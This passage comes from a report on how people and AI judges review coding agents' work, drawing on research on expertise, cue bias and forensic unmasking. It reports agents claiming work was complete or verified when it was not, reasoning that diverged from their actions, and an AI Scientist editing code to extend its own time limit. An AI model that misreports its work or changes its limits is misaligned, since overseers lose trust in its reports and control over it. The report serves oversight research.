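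Agents in this collection rarely misreported their actions. More often, they did real work but overstated the result. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its code and reported "Done", but it had sent the code to the wrong place. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service and assured the user that the program would start without hanging, but it hung on the next try. In both cases, a reviewer who checked the log would have found the tests the agent ran.

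The shares may understate how often agents misreport checks, because the collection contains only problems that users noticed, and a test that never ran is harder to notice than a program that hangs.

Reports of complete work deserve less trust than reports of partial completion or failure. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents had to build or improve other agents, nine of the agents' reports conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. In some of the nine, the agent said that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the code had never run in its final form. A reviewer therefore needs to check whether a test ran after the last edit.

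*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 sessions and reports that problems between developers and agents became less frequent from February 2025 to April 2026, while inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of those problems. Inaccurate self-reports did not necessarily become more common, because problems became less frequent overall.

### What reports leave out

A report can mislead a reviewer even if every claim in it is true. For *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,799 questions about what happened during 37 coding tasks, then had language models answer them from different records. The models scored 52.0% with only the agents' reports, 73.6% with everything that appeared in the terminal, and 92.7% with the full record. In one case, the agent discovered that a password change could cause a server error on a user's other devices,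 but its reports didn't explain when this would happen.

The missing information often concerned something the report did mention. For example, a report might mention a test without saying what it covered. Two people examined a sample of the gaps, and one judged that 55% were of this kind, the other 59%. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly, so a reviewer who knows what to ask can get much of the missing information. Expertise could help here, since an engineer who knows payments would think to ask what happens when a charge succeeds but the reply never arrives. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, because all their readers were language models.

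Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. If the plan for the payments change included a test for double charges, a mention of that test in the report is weak evidence that the agent ran it.

The agent's written reasoning is also a poor substitute for the record of its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite research in which models' stated reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers. A reviewer who checks only the reasoning could therefore miss that the agent skipped a test.

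Software can compare reports with logs, but its accuracy varies. Yang and colleagues built a checker that caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Given only a simple request, the same underlying model caught 60%. The checker that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used was far too lenient. They read 99 claims by hand and judged 63 unsupported, but the checker had accepted 37 of those 63. They drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

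### What a log can settle

The table applies these findings to a fuller version of the payments summary.

| Claim | Evidence to check | What this can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the payment tests" | The command and its output | Whether the tests cover double charges |
| "All tests pass" | The last full run after the final edit | Whether the tests are any good |
| "I checked every caller" | Files opened, compared with a search for callers | Whether the agent understood what it read |
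| "The work took 50 minutes" | Start and end times | How much of a person's time it took |
| "No customer can be charged twice" | The code, and a test that retries a successful charge | Cases that nobody thought to test |
| "Equivalent to 40 hours of work" | Other estimates, or recorded times for similar tasks | How long this task would have taken a person |

Someone who knows little about payments could check most of the evidence in the first four rows. Task-specific knowledge matters more for the last column and for the claim about double charges, because a reviewer has to know which test would expose the fault. Even experts may need a prompt to compare a claim with its evidence, as Ma and colleagues showed in their study with planted errors.

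## Choosing reviewers and testing whether cues move them

An organisation that needs a reviewer for the payments change could ask an engineer with twenty years in software, a payments specialist, someone who has spent months studying how agents fail, or another AI model. The experiments on other professions don't show which of them would best resist irrelevant cues, because experienced people did so in some studies and not in others. Research on how expertise develops may explain the difference and suggests what to look for in a reviewer.

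### When experience turns into skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that experience produces skill only under two conditions. The situation has to contain reliable signs of the right answer, and people need enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. Klein was one of the psychologists who admire expert judgement and study people such as fire commanders, while Kahneman was one of those who have shown that simple formulas often predict outcomes better than professionals do. They spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed.

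Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Experts who forecast political events years ahead do no better than people who read newspapers, because there are no reliable signs to learn.

Kahneman and Klein also argue that people rely on the mental shortcuts behind biased judgements only when they lack a skilled response to the task. This is hard to test, because whenever an expert follows an irrelevant cue, one can say the expert must have lacked the skill. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers have to measure skill separately, as the Dutch study of doctors did with its test of disease knowledge.

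*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) lists five things that competence depends on: knowledge of the field, certain psychological traits, the cognitive skill to make hard decisions, good decision strategies, and a suitable task. Shanteau's review found that livestock judges, test pilots and accountants performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors performed poorly. Nurses, doctors and auditors did well at some of their tasks and badly at others.

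Kahneman and Klein think experts are normally skilled at some tasks in their field but not others, which they call fractionated expertise. They report Shanteau's view that auditors who handle hard data well, such as the money customers owe, may do much worse with signs of fraud. Many of the dilution experiments on auditors asked about fraud, so they may have tested experienced people on one of their weaker tasks. *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* argues that experience alone is unlikely to produce expert performance in many accounting tasks.

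Reputation is a doubtful substitute for evidence of skill. Some researchers identify experts by asking their colleagues, and Kahneman and Klein defend this method when colleagues can see results, such as one fire captain losing fewer buildings than another. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against relying on credentials or reputation, because real expertise should produce reproducibly better performance. Few teams record which reviewers approved faulty changes, so a team's opinion of who reviews well probably rests on reputation.

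### Learning what to ignore

People who are good at a task can still be influenced by irrelevant details. Shanteau counted soil judges, who classify soil by examining samples, among the skilled professions. Yet *Reducing the influence of irrelevant information on experienced decision makers* (Gaeth and Shanteau, 1984) reports that irrelevant information influenced 12 experienced student soil judges. A lecture on the problem barely helped, but interactive practice then significantly reduced the influence and made their judgements more accurate. When the researchers retested five of the judges more than a year later, the benefit seemed to have lasted.

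The study is very small. Everyone had the lecture before the practice, so the improvement may have needed both the lecture and the practice, or may have come partly from judging more soil. But the result agrees with the Brazilian experiment in which doctors practised telling similar diseases apart. In both studies, people worked through examples from their own subject.

*Experience Effects in Auditing* (Bonner, 1990) tested whether experience helps auditors recognise what is irrelevant. The experiment compared assessments of control risk, the chance that a client's own checks will miss a serious error, with assessments of analytical risk, the chance that the auditor's comparisons (of actual sales with expected sales, for example) will miss one. Auditors with about two years' experience regularly assess control risk but have much less practice with analytical risk. If the benefit of experience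 comes from task-specific knowledge, auditors with six or seven years' experience should have a larger advantage over them in analytical risk than in control risk.

Bonner gave 66 auditors from two firms a list of 16 factors and asked which were relevant to one of these risks. Half of the factors were irrelevant but sounded plausible. For example, the number of independent data sources matters for analytical risk, but the method of projecting errors from a sample doesn't, because it belongs to a different kind of test. At one firm, experienced auditors did much better than juniors on analytical risk and about the same on control risk, as predicted. At the other firm, experience made no significant difference for either risk.

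Experienced auditors at the two firms recognised the relevant factors equally well, but those at the second firm accepted many more irrelevant ones. Bonner found that the first firm used a form for assessing analytical risk, with detailed instructions on which factors counted, while the second had no form and less guidance. This suggests that years of practice can teach people to recognise relevant factors without teaching them to ignore irrelevant ones. However, the comparison rests on only about 14 experienced auditors, and the firms may have differed in other ways.

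A second experiment, with 64 other auditors, measured how closely pairs of auditors agreed on the importance of each factor. A score of 1 means complete agreement.

| Auditors | Control risk | Analytical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| More experienced | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The gap is larger for the task that juniors rarely do, which again suggests that task-specific knowledge explains it. But people can agree on the wrong weights, and Bonner had no independent standard for the right ones.

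People can also be affected by a factor they recognise as irrelevant. In Kemmelmeier's experiments, telling people to separate useful facts from useless ones didn't reduce dilution. *Reducing Bias in Personnel Selection Decisions*, a study of 173 students rating applicants for a police job, reports that drawing people's attention to irrelevant information helped. But those students learned which specific variables don't predict job performance, which is closer to the first firm's form than to a general instruction.

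### Finance professionals and past returns

The clearest case in which experts were less anchored than novices comes from finance. In *How Much Does Expertise Reduce Behavioral Biases?*, Kaustia, Alho and Puttonen (2008) asked 300 Scandinavian finance professionals and 213 university students what long-term returns they expected from shares. In three experiments, the researchers varied the background information participants saw. The starting value had a very large effect on the students' estimates and a much smaller one on the professionals'. The effect on professionals was still large enough to matter economically, even among the more experienced.

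This result doesn't fit the theory well, because Kahneman and Klein class the future value of individual shares as close to unpredictable. If professionals can't learn to forecast well, forecasting skill can't have protected them. They may instead have already had a figure in mind. Someone who has used an expected return of 7% for years can stick to that figure when shown an anchor, whether or not the figure is accurate.

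Part of the gap may also have been reasonable. The background information was about past returns, which professionals already knew and many students probably didn't, so the students had better reason to shift. The study shows that experts moved less, but not how much of the difference was due to protection from bias.

### Does reviewing agents' work build skill?

The double-charge question meets the first of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because a retry that creates a new idempotency key is a reliable sign of a fault. The feedback condition is harder to meet. The fault charges someone twice only when a charge succeeds and the reply gets lost, which might not happen for months, and the customer will then complain to the support team rather than the reviewer. If the reviewer rejects a sound change, nobody may ever find out that it was sound.

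Suppose a reviewer approves 100 changes and 10 are faulty. If two of those faults come to light within a year and the reviewer hears about only one, they could reasonably believe that 99% of their approvals were right when the true figure is 90%.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A reviewer of agents' work could make a similar mistake by trusting tidy changes and scrutinising untidy ones. If 10% of both are faulty, and close scrutiny finds 80% of faults while a quick look finds 20%, the reviewer will find faults in 8% of the untidy changes but only 2% of the tidy ones, and may wrongly conclude that tidy changes are more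 reliable.

| Changes | Truly faulty | Faults the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy (quick look) | 10% | 2% |
| Untidy (close scrutiny) | 10% | 8% |

Untidy changes look four times as risky as tidy ones in the reviewer's own records, so each year of experience would strengthen the reviewer's trust in an irrelevant cue. The organisation can correct this by having someone thoroughly check a random sample of approved changes and tell the original reviewer the results.

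Reviewers also need to know how agents fail, which experts in the subject may not. Passi and Singh list knowledge of a system's limits and typical failures among the conditions for effective oversight, along with the ability to observe the agent, control it and intervene in time. They cite Sakana AI's AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research. When its experiments ran over the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A scientist who knows the field well might check the results carefully but not think to check whether the system had changed the limits set for it.

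Knowledge of payments stays useful for years, but knowledge of how agents fail can go out of date when a new model comes out. Better agents also give reviewers less practice at finding faults. Passi and Singh point out that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and mistakes are harder to notice.

### The bias blind spot

People tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Fund managers have strong financial reasons to overcome it. Menkhoff and Nikiforow compared fund managers who accept behavioural finance, the study of how psychological biases affect markets, with those who don't. The managers who accepted it thought biases influenced markets more, but they described their own behaviour in almost the same way as the others did.

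These managers may have corrected their own biases and described themselves accurately, since the comparison covers what they believed, not how well they invested. That explanation is less likely for finance professionals in general, because Kaustia and colleagues found in their anchoring study that past returns influenced professionals who weren't conscious of it.

Introspection is little help because, as Kahneman and Klein explain, an intuition based on skill feels the same as one based on a misleading cue. They add that people in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes tend to recognise the limits of their expertise. Structural engineers, for example, will refer a question to someone who knows the material better. An engineer who declines to judge a database change because they only know payments shows a useful quality in a reviewer, but this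 doesn't prove that they can resist a claim about 40 hours.

### The paired-version test

An organisation can measure a cue's influence directly with a paired-version test. For each of several agent-written changes, it prepares two versions of the page that differ in only one line. In the payments example, one version has the line "equivalent to 40 hours of work" and the other has a neutral line of similar length, such as the name of the code repository.

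Each reviewer sees one randomly chosen version of each change, because a reviewer who saw both would remember the first. Each reviewer sees the cue on half of their changes, so that a lenient reviewer affects both sides of the comparison equally. Each test should change only one cue. If a version adds both the hours and the sponsor's name, nobody can tell which had the effect.

The neutral line helps separate the effect of the claim from the effect of adding any text. Brown and colleagues made a similar comparison in their experiment on AI judges and found that a note naming a source without stating a conclusion had about the same effect as filler of the same length.

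Some of the changes should contain planted faults, so the test measures accuracy as well as the shift. The invented results below show why the test needs both measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty changes that reviewers reject and the share of sound changes they approve.

| Version | Faulty changes approved | Sound changes approved | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
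| Neutral line | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| Claim of 40 hours | 45% | 90% | 72.5% |

The claim makes reviewers 50% more likely to approve a faulty change, but balanced accuracy barely falls because they also approve more sound ones. Measuring only accuracy would therefore miss most of the effect. The shift in approval rate is also not enough by itself, because a reviewer who approves everything could look good simply because no cue can raise their approval rate.

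Deciding which changes are faulty is hard. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI reviewers on 90 agent-written patches, or small code changes, that automated tests had labelled right or wrong. They checked the labels against written rules and changed 11. Even then, for 32 of the 55 patches they counted as wrong, the task description may not have required what the failing test checked.

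Planting the fault in a working change avoids much of this trouble. A payments engineer could alter the retry to create a new key each time, then write a test that passes on the original and fails on the altered version. The team must hide the test from reviewers and keep faulty changes out of the live service. Reviewers should know that the team runs these experiments, but not which changes are part of them.

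### Analysing the results

A simple model separates the cue's effect from differences between reviewers and between changes:

approval = reviewer's leniency + quality of the change + a × cue + b × cue × expert

Here "cue" is 1 when the cue is present and 0 otherwise, and "expert" is 1 for experts and 0 for others. The non-experts' shift is a and the experts' shift is a + b, so protection is −b. The team should fit the model separately to faulty and sound changes, because a cue may affect reviews of the two differently.

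Teams also need a way to measure expertise, and job titles are a poor one. A team could adapt Bonner's list by showing reviewers 16 facts before they see any changes and asking which ones bear on whether a customer could pay twice. The list would mix relevant facts, such as what happens when a charge succeeds but the reply gets lost, with plausible distractors, such as the format of the retry log.

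If the team wants to show that a cue has no important effect, it should decide in advance how large a shift would matter. Shen and colleagues did this when they compared how thoroughly an AI reviewer worked at two settings. They set the limit at 15 percentage points more wrong patches accepted at the cheaper setting. For Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was 1.8 points, with a margin of error from −6.5 to 10.8, so even the worst plausible case was within the limit. For two smaller models, a difference above the limit remained possible.

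### How many reviewers a test needs

The number of reviewers needed depends on d, the smallest shift worth detecting, measured in standard deviations. If each reviewer judges one change, a test needs about 15.7 / d² reviewers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the usual 5% significance level. The figures in the table are rounded and include a small correction for sample size.

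| Effect to detect | Reviewers per version | Total for a shift | Total for protection of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 | about 500 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 350 | about 1,400 |

The last column is about four times the one before it because protection is a difference between two shifts. Even these numbers are too low if expertise protects reviewers only partly. If a cue moves non-experts by 0.5 and experts by 0.25, protection is 0.25, and detecting it takes about 2,000 people. For an effect of 0.15, like that of the job titles at Microsoft, it would take roughly 700 reviewers per version just to show that the cue mattered.

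The test is more practical if each person reviews several changes. Suppose 30 reviewers each judge 20 changes, ten of them faulty, and usually approve about 30% of the faulty ones. The team then has 150 reviews of faulty changes with the cue and 150 without it. The margin of error on the shift in approval rate is about 10 percentage points, or somewhat more if the cue affects some people much more than others, so the team would probably detect a shift of 15 points.

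The same data can't show whether experts are better protected. If 15 of the reviewers are experts, the margin of error on the difference between experts and non-experts is about 21 points. Most organisations can therefore find out whether a cue moves their reviewers on average, but must rely on published research to learn which reviewers it moves least. Even this small test takes 300 hours at half an hour per change.

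This test can't reliably identify individuals who resist the cue, because each person judges only five faulty changes with the cue and five without. A reviewer who approves 30% of faulty changes with or without the cue still has about a 15% chance of approving at least two more with it than without it. A reviewer whose approval rate doubles from 30% to 60% because of the cue has about a 25% chance of showing no increase.

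A manager who certified every reviewer who showed no increase would therefore certify a quarter of those whom the cue affects that strongly. Even with 50 faulty changes in each version, the margin of error for one reviewer would be about 18 points, and the reviewer would probably work out the purpose of the test long before finishing it.

### AI systems as reviewers

An AI model may not be a neutral check on human reviewers, even though it can review any number of changes and has no manager to please. In an experiment by Brown and colleagues, a false note overturned up to 40% of an AI judge's correct verdicts. The experiment covered four judges and five collections of agent runs. Each judge assessed each run three times without a note and three times with a note that contradicted its usual verdict.

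In a related test with one of the judges, a note stating that a fault was present had far more influence than one asking the judge to check for it. Notes attributed to a domain expert had the most influence, and those attributed to an earlier AI judge had the least. Confident notes had more influence than hedged ones, but even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

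False notes that a run had failed usually led reviewers to reverse more correct verdicts than false notes that it had succeeded. The opposite happened on a set of coding tasks in which the agent had often produced passing tests. The payments change resembles those tasks, since a false approval would come with passing tests.

More investigation didn't reliably help. The two Claude judges changed more correct verdicts when they took more steps, while the other two models changed fewer. This doesn't show that investigating caused the errors, because harder runs may both take more steps and leave the judge less certain. But it is a reason not to assume that a more thorough judge will resist a misleading note.

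Brown and colleagues then tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The notes sometimes changed a wrong verdict to a right one, so the table shows how each remedy affected changes in both directions.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Requirement to cite evidence | 16% | 19% |
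| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second check of "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 runs right without a note. If every run had a contradicting note, it would lose about 14 correct verdicts and gain 6, leaving 72. With a one-line instruction not to defer, it would lose 4 and gain 2 or 3, leaving about 78. This instruction was the best of the four, but the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other cues.

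Nobody has given these runs and notes to human reviewers, so the experiment can't show whether people would do better. People did do better on a simpler task. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment by Cherep, Maes and Singh in which 14 language models played a game where players pay to reveal hidden prizes before choosing a basket. When the game highlighted information that wasn't worth having, people used it 57% of the time and most of the models used it 83–100% of the time. The models were older ones, up to the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, and those that spent more effort on reasoning behaved more like people, so the results may overstate the gap for current models.

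AI reviewers miss faults even when nobody misleads them. The table shows how often the models in Shen and colleagues' study accepted the 55 wrong patches when set to low or high effort.

| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

These cases were difficult because every wrong patch had already passed the benchmark's standard tests, and some of the labels are debatable. Across all settings, the models rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones. If 20% of a team's changes are faulty, a rejection at those rates raises the probability of a fault to about 55%, which is a good reason to look again. An approval lowers it only to 14%, so it provides little reassurance.

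AI reviewers are easier to test than human ones. A model can review the same change with and without a cue and have no memory of the first version when it reviews the second. The 810 reviews that Shen and colleagues analysed cost about $33 in model fees, so a team could afford to run hundreds of trials, which would exhaust a person. The result applies only to the model, instructions and cue tested, so the team would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

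### Staffing choices and their costs

The evidence favours choosing reviewers for their task-specific knowledge over years of experience or rank, but there is less evidence on how to combine that knowledge with knowledge of agents. The table below uses invented figures, in which 60 of every 100 faults are about payments, such as a retry that creates a new key. The other 40 are about how the agent worked, such as a test that never ran after the final edit. Where two people review, I assume that they work independently and that either can catch a fault.

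| Reviewers | Payments faults caught | Agent faults caught | Caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments expert | 80% | 30% | 60 |
| Specialist in agent failures | 30% | 80% | 50 |
| Payments expert trained in agent failures | 80% | 60% | 72 |
| Two payments experts | 96% | 51% | 78 |
| Payments expert and agent specialist | 86% | 86% | 86 |

The mixed pair does best because each person covers the other's weak area, but it takes twice as many hours as a single reviewer, and its advantage shrinks if one learns the other's verdict before finishing. Training the payments expert costs less per review, but the organisation has to pay for the training and update it as agents change. The soil judges' results suggest training with worked examples, such as real transcripts with known failures, instead of a lecture.

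An agent specialist could serve several teams, which makes the role practical where payments experts are scarce. For low-risk work, such as a change to documentation, one trained reviewer may be enough.

These figures describe how well reviewers find faults. No study has tested whether people who know how agents fail are less susceptible to irrelevant cues. That seems likely for some cues, since someone who has seen many agents report unfinished work as complete should be less impressed by a confident summary. There is no obvious reason why that experience would make a reviewer less influenced by a senior sponsor's name.

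A premortem can help any of these reviewers use what they know. In this quick exercise, which Klein developed, people imagine that a plan has already failed and spend two minutes writing down why. Before approving the payments change, the reviewers could imagine that it has charged a customer twice and list the possible causes. Kahneman and Klein recommend premortems for reducing overconfidence, though nobody seems to have tested them on agents' work.

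Expertise helps a reviewer little without the time to use it. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the experts who worked most carefully finished the least work, so an organisation that rewards reviewers for the number of changes they approve will push its best people towards reading the summary instead of the change itself. If a careful review of the payments change takes two hours and a quick one takes 15 minutes, a team with 20 such changes a week needs 40 hours of review instead of 5. Those 40 hours are a full-time job and should be subtracted from any estimate of the hours the agents save.

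Reviewers also need the authority to reject work. Passi and Singh warn that people who are formally responsible for an agent but can't supervise it properly end up blamed for failures that others caused. They recommend assigning oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and subject knowledge to intervene. For the payments change, the engineer must be able to block the merge without the sponsoring manager's permission, and the manager must accept that some sound changes will ship late.

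## Deciding what reviewers see, and in what order

If an organisation can't find reviewers who ignore the line about 40 hours, it can remove the line. Masking means hiding a cue from reviewers, either permanently or until they have recorded a first judgement. In software estimation, hiding misleading information from people worked better than any other remedy. Forensic scientists have developed the most detailed procedures for deciding what to hide and when to show it.

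### From the evidence to the suspect

A fingerprint examiner compares a print from a crime scene, which may be smudged, with a clean print from a suspect. An examiner who studies the suspect's print first may start to find its features in the smudged one. After the Madrid train bombing, FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a print from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways bias could have entered. A computer search had suggested Mayfield, the examiners compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each alone, and the colleagues who verified the match knew the first examiner's conclusion.

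Sequential unmasking reverses that order. The examiner analyses and documents the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. In the original version, examiners could then change their analysis as much as they liked, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too loose, because a documented change may still come from bias. They proposed a stricter version, linear sequential unmasking:

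1. Examine the evidence alone and write down what it shows.
2. State how confident you are in each judgement.
3. Look at the reference material (the suspect's print).
4. Revise only within set limits, and log every change.

They leave the limits on changing a first analysis to the laboratory. It could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the analysis without deleting anything. It could also base the limits on the examiner's confidence, since a tentative judgement is easy to revise honestly, but reversing a confident one might need a blind check by another examiner.

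An expanded version of the procedure now covers everything in the case file. Quigley-McBride and colleagues provide a worksheet for rating each item from 1 to 5 on its power to bias, its subjectivity and its irrelevance to the task. Examiners see items with high ratings late or not at all. For another examiner's verdict on the same material, they suggest 4 for biasing power, 3 for subjectivity and 5 for irrelevance. The verdict gets the highest irrelevance score, even though it is usually informative, because a verifier's job is to give an independent opinion.

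### Does it reduce bias?

Irrelevant context has influenced practising examiners' judgements of fingerprints, handwriting, bloodstain patterns and other evidence in studies listed by Quigley-McBride and colleagues. Even without such context, fingerprint examiners in one study they cite contradicted themselves about 10% of the time when they saw the same prints twice. A machine's output can also be an irrelevant cue. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants thought a face looked more like a criminal's if they believed the software had found a closer match, although that information was random.

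The best evidence that masking helps in real casework comes from firearms examiners, who judge whether marks on bullets and cartridge cases came from the same gun. According to Forensic Resources' summary of *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a 2020 field study, the odds that two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence were about five times as large when the second was blind to the first one's work. If examiners who know the earlier conclusion disagree in 5% of cases (an invented figure), odds five times as large would mean disagreement in about 21%. This suggests that many of the ordinary second opinions were partly shaped by the first, though it doesn't prove that the blind examiners were more accurate. Higher-status examiners also strongly influenced how discussions ended, which is a reason to record verdicts before discussion.

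Delaying a cue instead of hiding it permanently may achieve very little. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, 84% of whom had no experience of risk assessment, to apply a standard scale to a fictitious sex offender. The scale uses facts such as age and criminal record, and gave a below-average risk of reoffending. Participants then said whether their own assessment was above, below or equal to the score. Some also read facts that the scale doesn't use, such as a lack of empathy with the victim.

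| When participants saw the irrelevant facts | Departed from the score |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before applying the scale | 76% |
| After learning the score, before their own assessment | 72% |

Hiding the facts had a large effect, but delaying them had almost none. Two supporters of sequential unmasking, Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, objected that the method calls for excluding irrelevant facts altogether. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) reply that forensic psychologists often have little guidance on which facts are relevant, so complete exclusion isn't realistic in their field. They agree that researchers still need to test the rest of the method, and to test it on experts.

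The order in that experiment also differed from the one Dror and colleagues propose. Participants calculated a score before they saw the irrelevant facts, but they hadn't yet committed to an opinion. The result is therefore evidence against putting the 40-hour line at the bottom of the page and asking for a verdict after it, but it doesn't show whether participants would have changed a verdict they had already recorded.

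### The objection that context helps

Some forensic scientists object to masking, arguing that people who know more make better decisions. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Thompson, based on a mathematical model of forensic decisions. Irrelevant context can lower how much evidence an examiner requires to declare a match, and in the model, a lower threshold can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person.

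The same thing could happen with the payments change. Suppose an engineer normally approves a change when it seems at least 90% likely to be sound, but accepts 80% when a senior manager has sponsored it. The engineer knows no more about the code, but now approves some changes with a one-in-five chance of a fault.

Thompson's argument covers only irrelevant context. It doesn't answer an engineer who says that a senior colleague knows about an undocumented downstream system, because that information could change the right answer. The original proposal for *Sequential Unmasking* answers this objection better. It lets scientists have information that helps them get reliable results, such as the material a stain is on, which may determine how to extract the DNA. A case manager who knows the whole case can decide what to test and how, while the analyst who interprets the result sees only what that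 step requires.

Applying the general argument about context means deciding, for each item, whether the reviewer needs it, when, and for which question. Even relevant items need an order. *Biased and Biasing* recommends starting with the most objective and least biasing evidence, so a detective would watch camera footage before reading witness statements.

### One transcript, three questions

Reviewers of the payments change may have to judge whether it is correct, whether the agent did the work it reported, and how long the work would have taken a person. Each judgment depends on different evidence, but a single "approve" button combines them. A coordinator, acting as the case manager, could release the material in the sequence below. It adapts the forensic procedure, and nobody has tested it on agent transcripts.

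| Item | Is it correct? | Was the stated work done? | How long for a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task statement | At the start, without names or urgency | At the start | At the start |
| Code changes | At the start, riskiest files first | When a claim refers to them | At the start |
| Tool outputs | After a first reading of the code | At the start | After an estimate, because they show run times |
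| Agent's summary | After a recorded verdict | At the start, as a list of claims | After an estimate |
| Author and sponsor | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Earlier verdicts | After a recorded verdict | After a recorded verdict | After an estimate |
| Claim about hours | Hidden | Hidden | After an estimate |

Reviewers need to see the task statement first, because they can't judge a change without knowing what it should do. The coordinator keeps the requirement "retry failed charges without charging anyone twice" and any real constraint, such as a bank's time limit. The coordinator removes the word "urgent", because the students in Yabesi and colleagues' study rated high-priority fixes as better written.

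The order of files can also affect a code review. Most review tools list files alphabetically. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes an experiment with 106 participants in which a bug in the first file was 64% more likely to be found than one in the last. The paper's own analysis of 330,343 changes to public projects found a much weaker pattern. Later bug fixes involved 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. Positions weren't assigned at random, so differences between the files may explain part of the gap. With each additional file in a change, the odds that a given file received any comment also fell by about 8.7%, which compounds to 60% over ten more files. If the retry logic is in a file called "utils", which would come near the end of an alphabetical list, the coordinator should move that file to the top.

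Reviewers can be shown the tests before the rest of the code. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli, 2020) summarises an earlier experiment in which developers who read the tests first found as many faults in the main code as other developers did, and more in the tests. They noticed fewer maintainability problems, which seems acceptable when the main worry is a test that doesn't really check for double charges.

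Before looking at any test results, the engineer writes down that a convincing test would have to retry a charge that has already gone through. The coordinator releases the tool outputs only after that. An engineer who has already written down a standard is less likely to base it on a long list of passing tests. The engineer would also find the line in the outputs showing that the double-charge test timed out.

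Suppose the engineer records this verdict: "A customer could pay twice, because every attempt creates a new key. High confidence." The coordinator then reveals the agent's summary, in which the agent explains that a shared library replaces the new key with the original before the request leaves the service. This is relevant information that the engineer had missed. The engineer opens the library, confirms this, changes the verdict and logs the reason. Under the stricter rule from Dror and colleagues, the reversal of a high-confidence verdict would also go to a second engineer who hasn't seen the first one's conclusion. If the only logged reason were that the agent seemed sure, the original verdict should stand.

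The sponsor's name doesn't help answer any of the three questions, but somebody needs to know who is responsible for the change. In Rahman and colleagues' survey on trust and evidence, 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. The coordinator can assure the reviewer that a named person will maintain the code, without saying who. If a careful review leaves real doubt, whoever makes the final merge decision can still use the author's track record as a tie-breaker.

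An engineer who answers all three questions should judge correctness first, then estimate hours, then check whether the agent did what it reported. That check comes last because reading a confident account of everything the agent did could raise the estimate of hours.

### A colleague's verdict and a colleague's finding

An earlier review can contain an opinion ("looks safe to me") and a finding ("this line creates a new key"). Hiding both protects the next reviewer's independence but may waste useful work.

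Spadini and colleagues asked 85 developers, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review a code change. Some could see an existing comment about a bug in it. The researchers expected the comment to help developers find another bug of the same type but distract them from bugs of other types. The comment made developers much more likely to find a second bug of the same type, but only when it concerned something reviewers rarely look for, in this case a missing check for an empty value. The researchers found no evidence that comments made anyone overlook other bugs, and they suggest that the usual practice of showing comments straight away could work better than separate reviews.

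That is a reasonable case for showing findings, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest distraction. The experiment also didn't include a colleague who had wrongly approved the change, which is the more worrying cue for an agent's work. As a compromise, the second engineer could record a verdict, then read the first engineer's specific findings, but not their overall verdict, and search again. The findings would still serve as a reminder during the second search, and the two verdicts would remain mostly independent.

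### Why more reviewers don't cure a shared bias

A manager who distrusts one estimate of hours might ask for three and average them. Averaging reduces scatter, the differences between reviewers that come from chance and personal judgement. It does nothing about an error they all share. When reviewers' scatter is independent,

mean squared error = bias² + scatter² / number of reviewers

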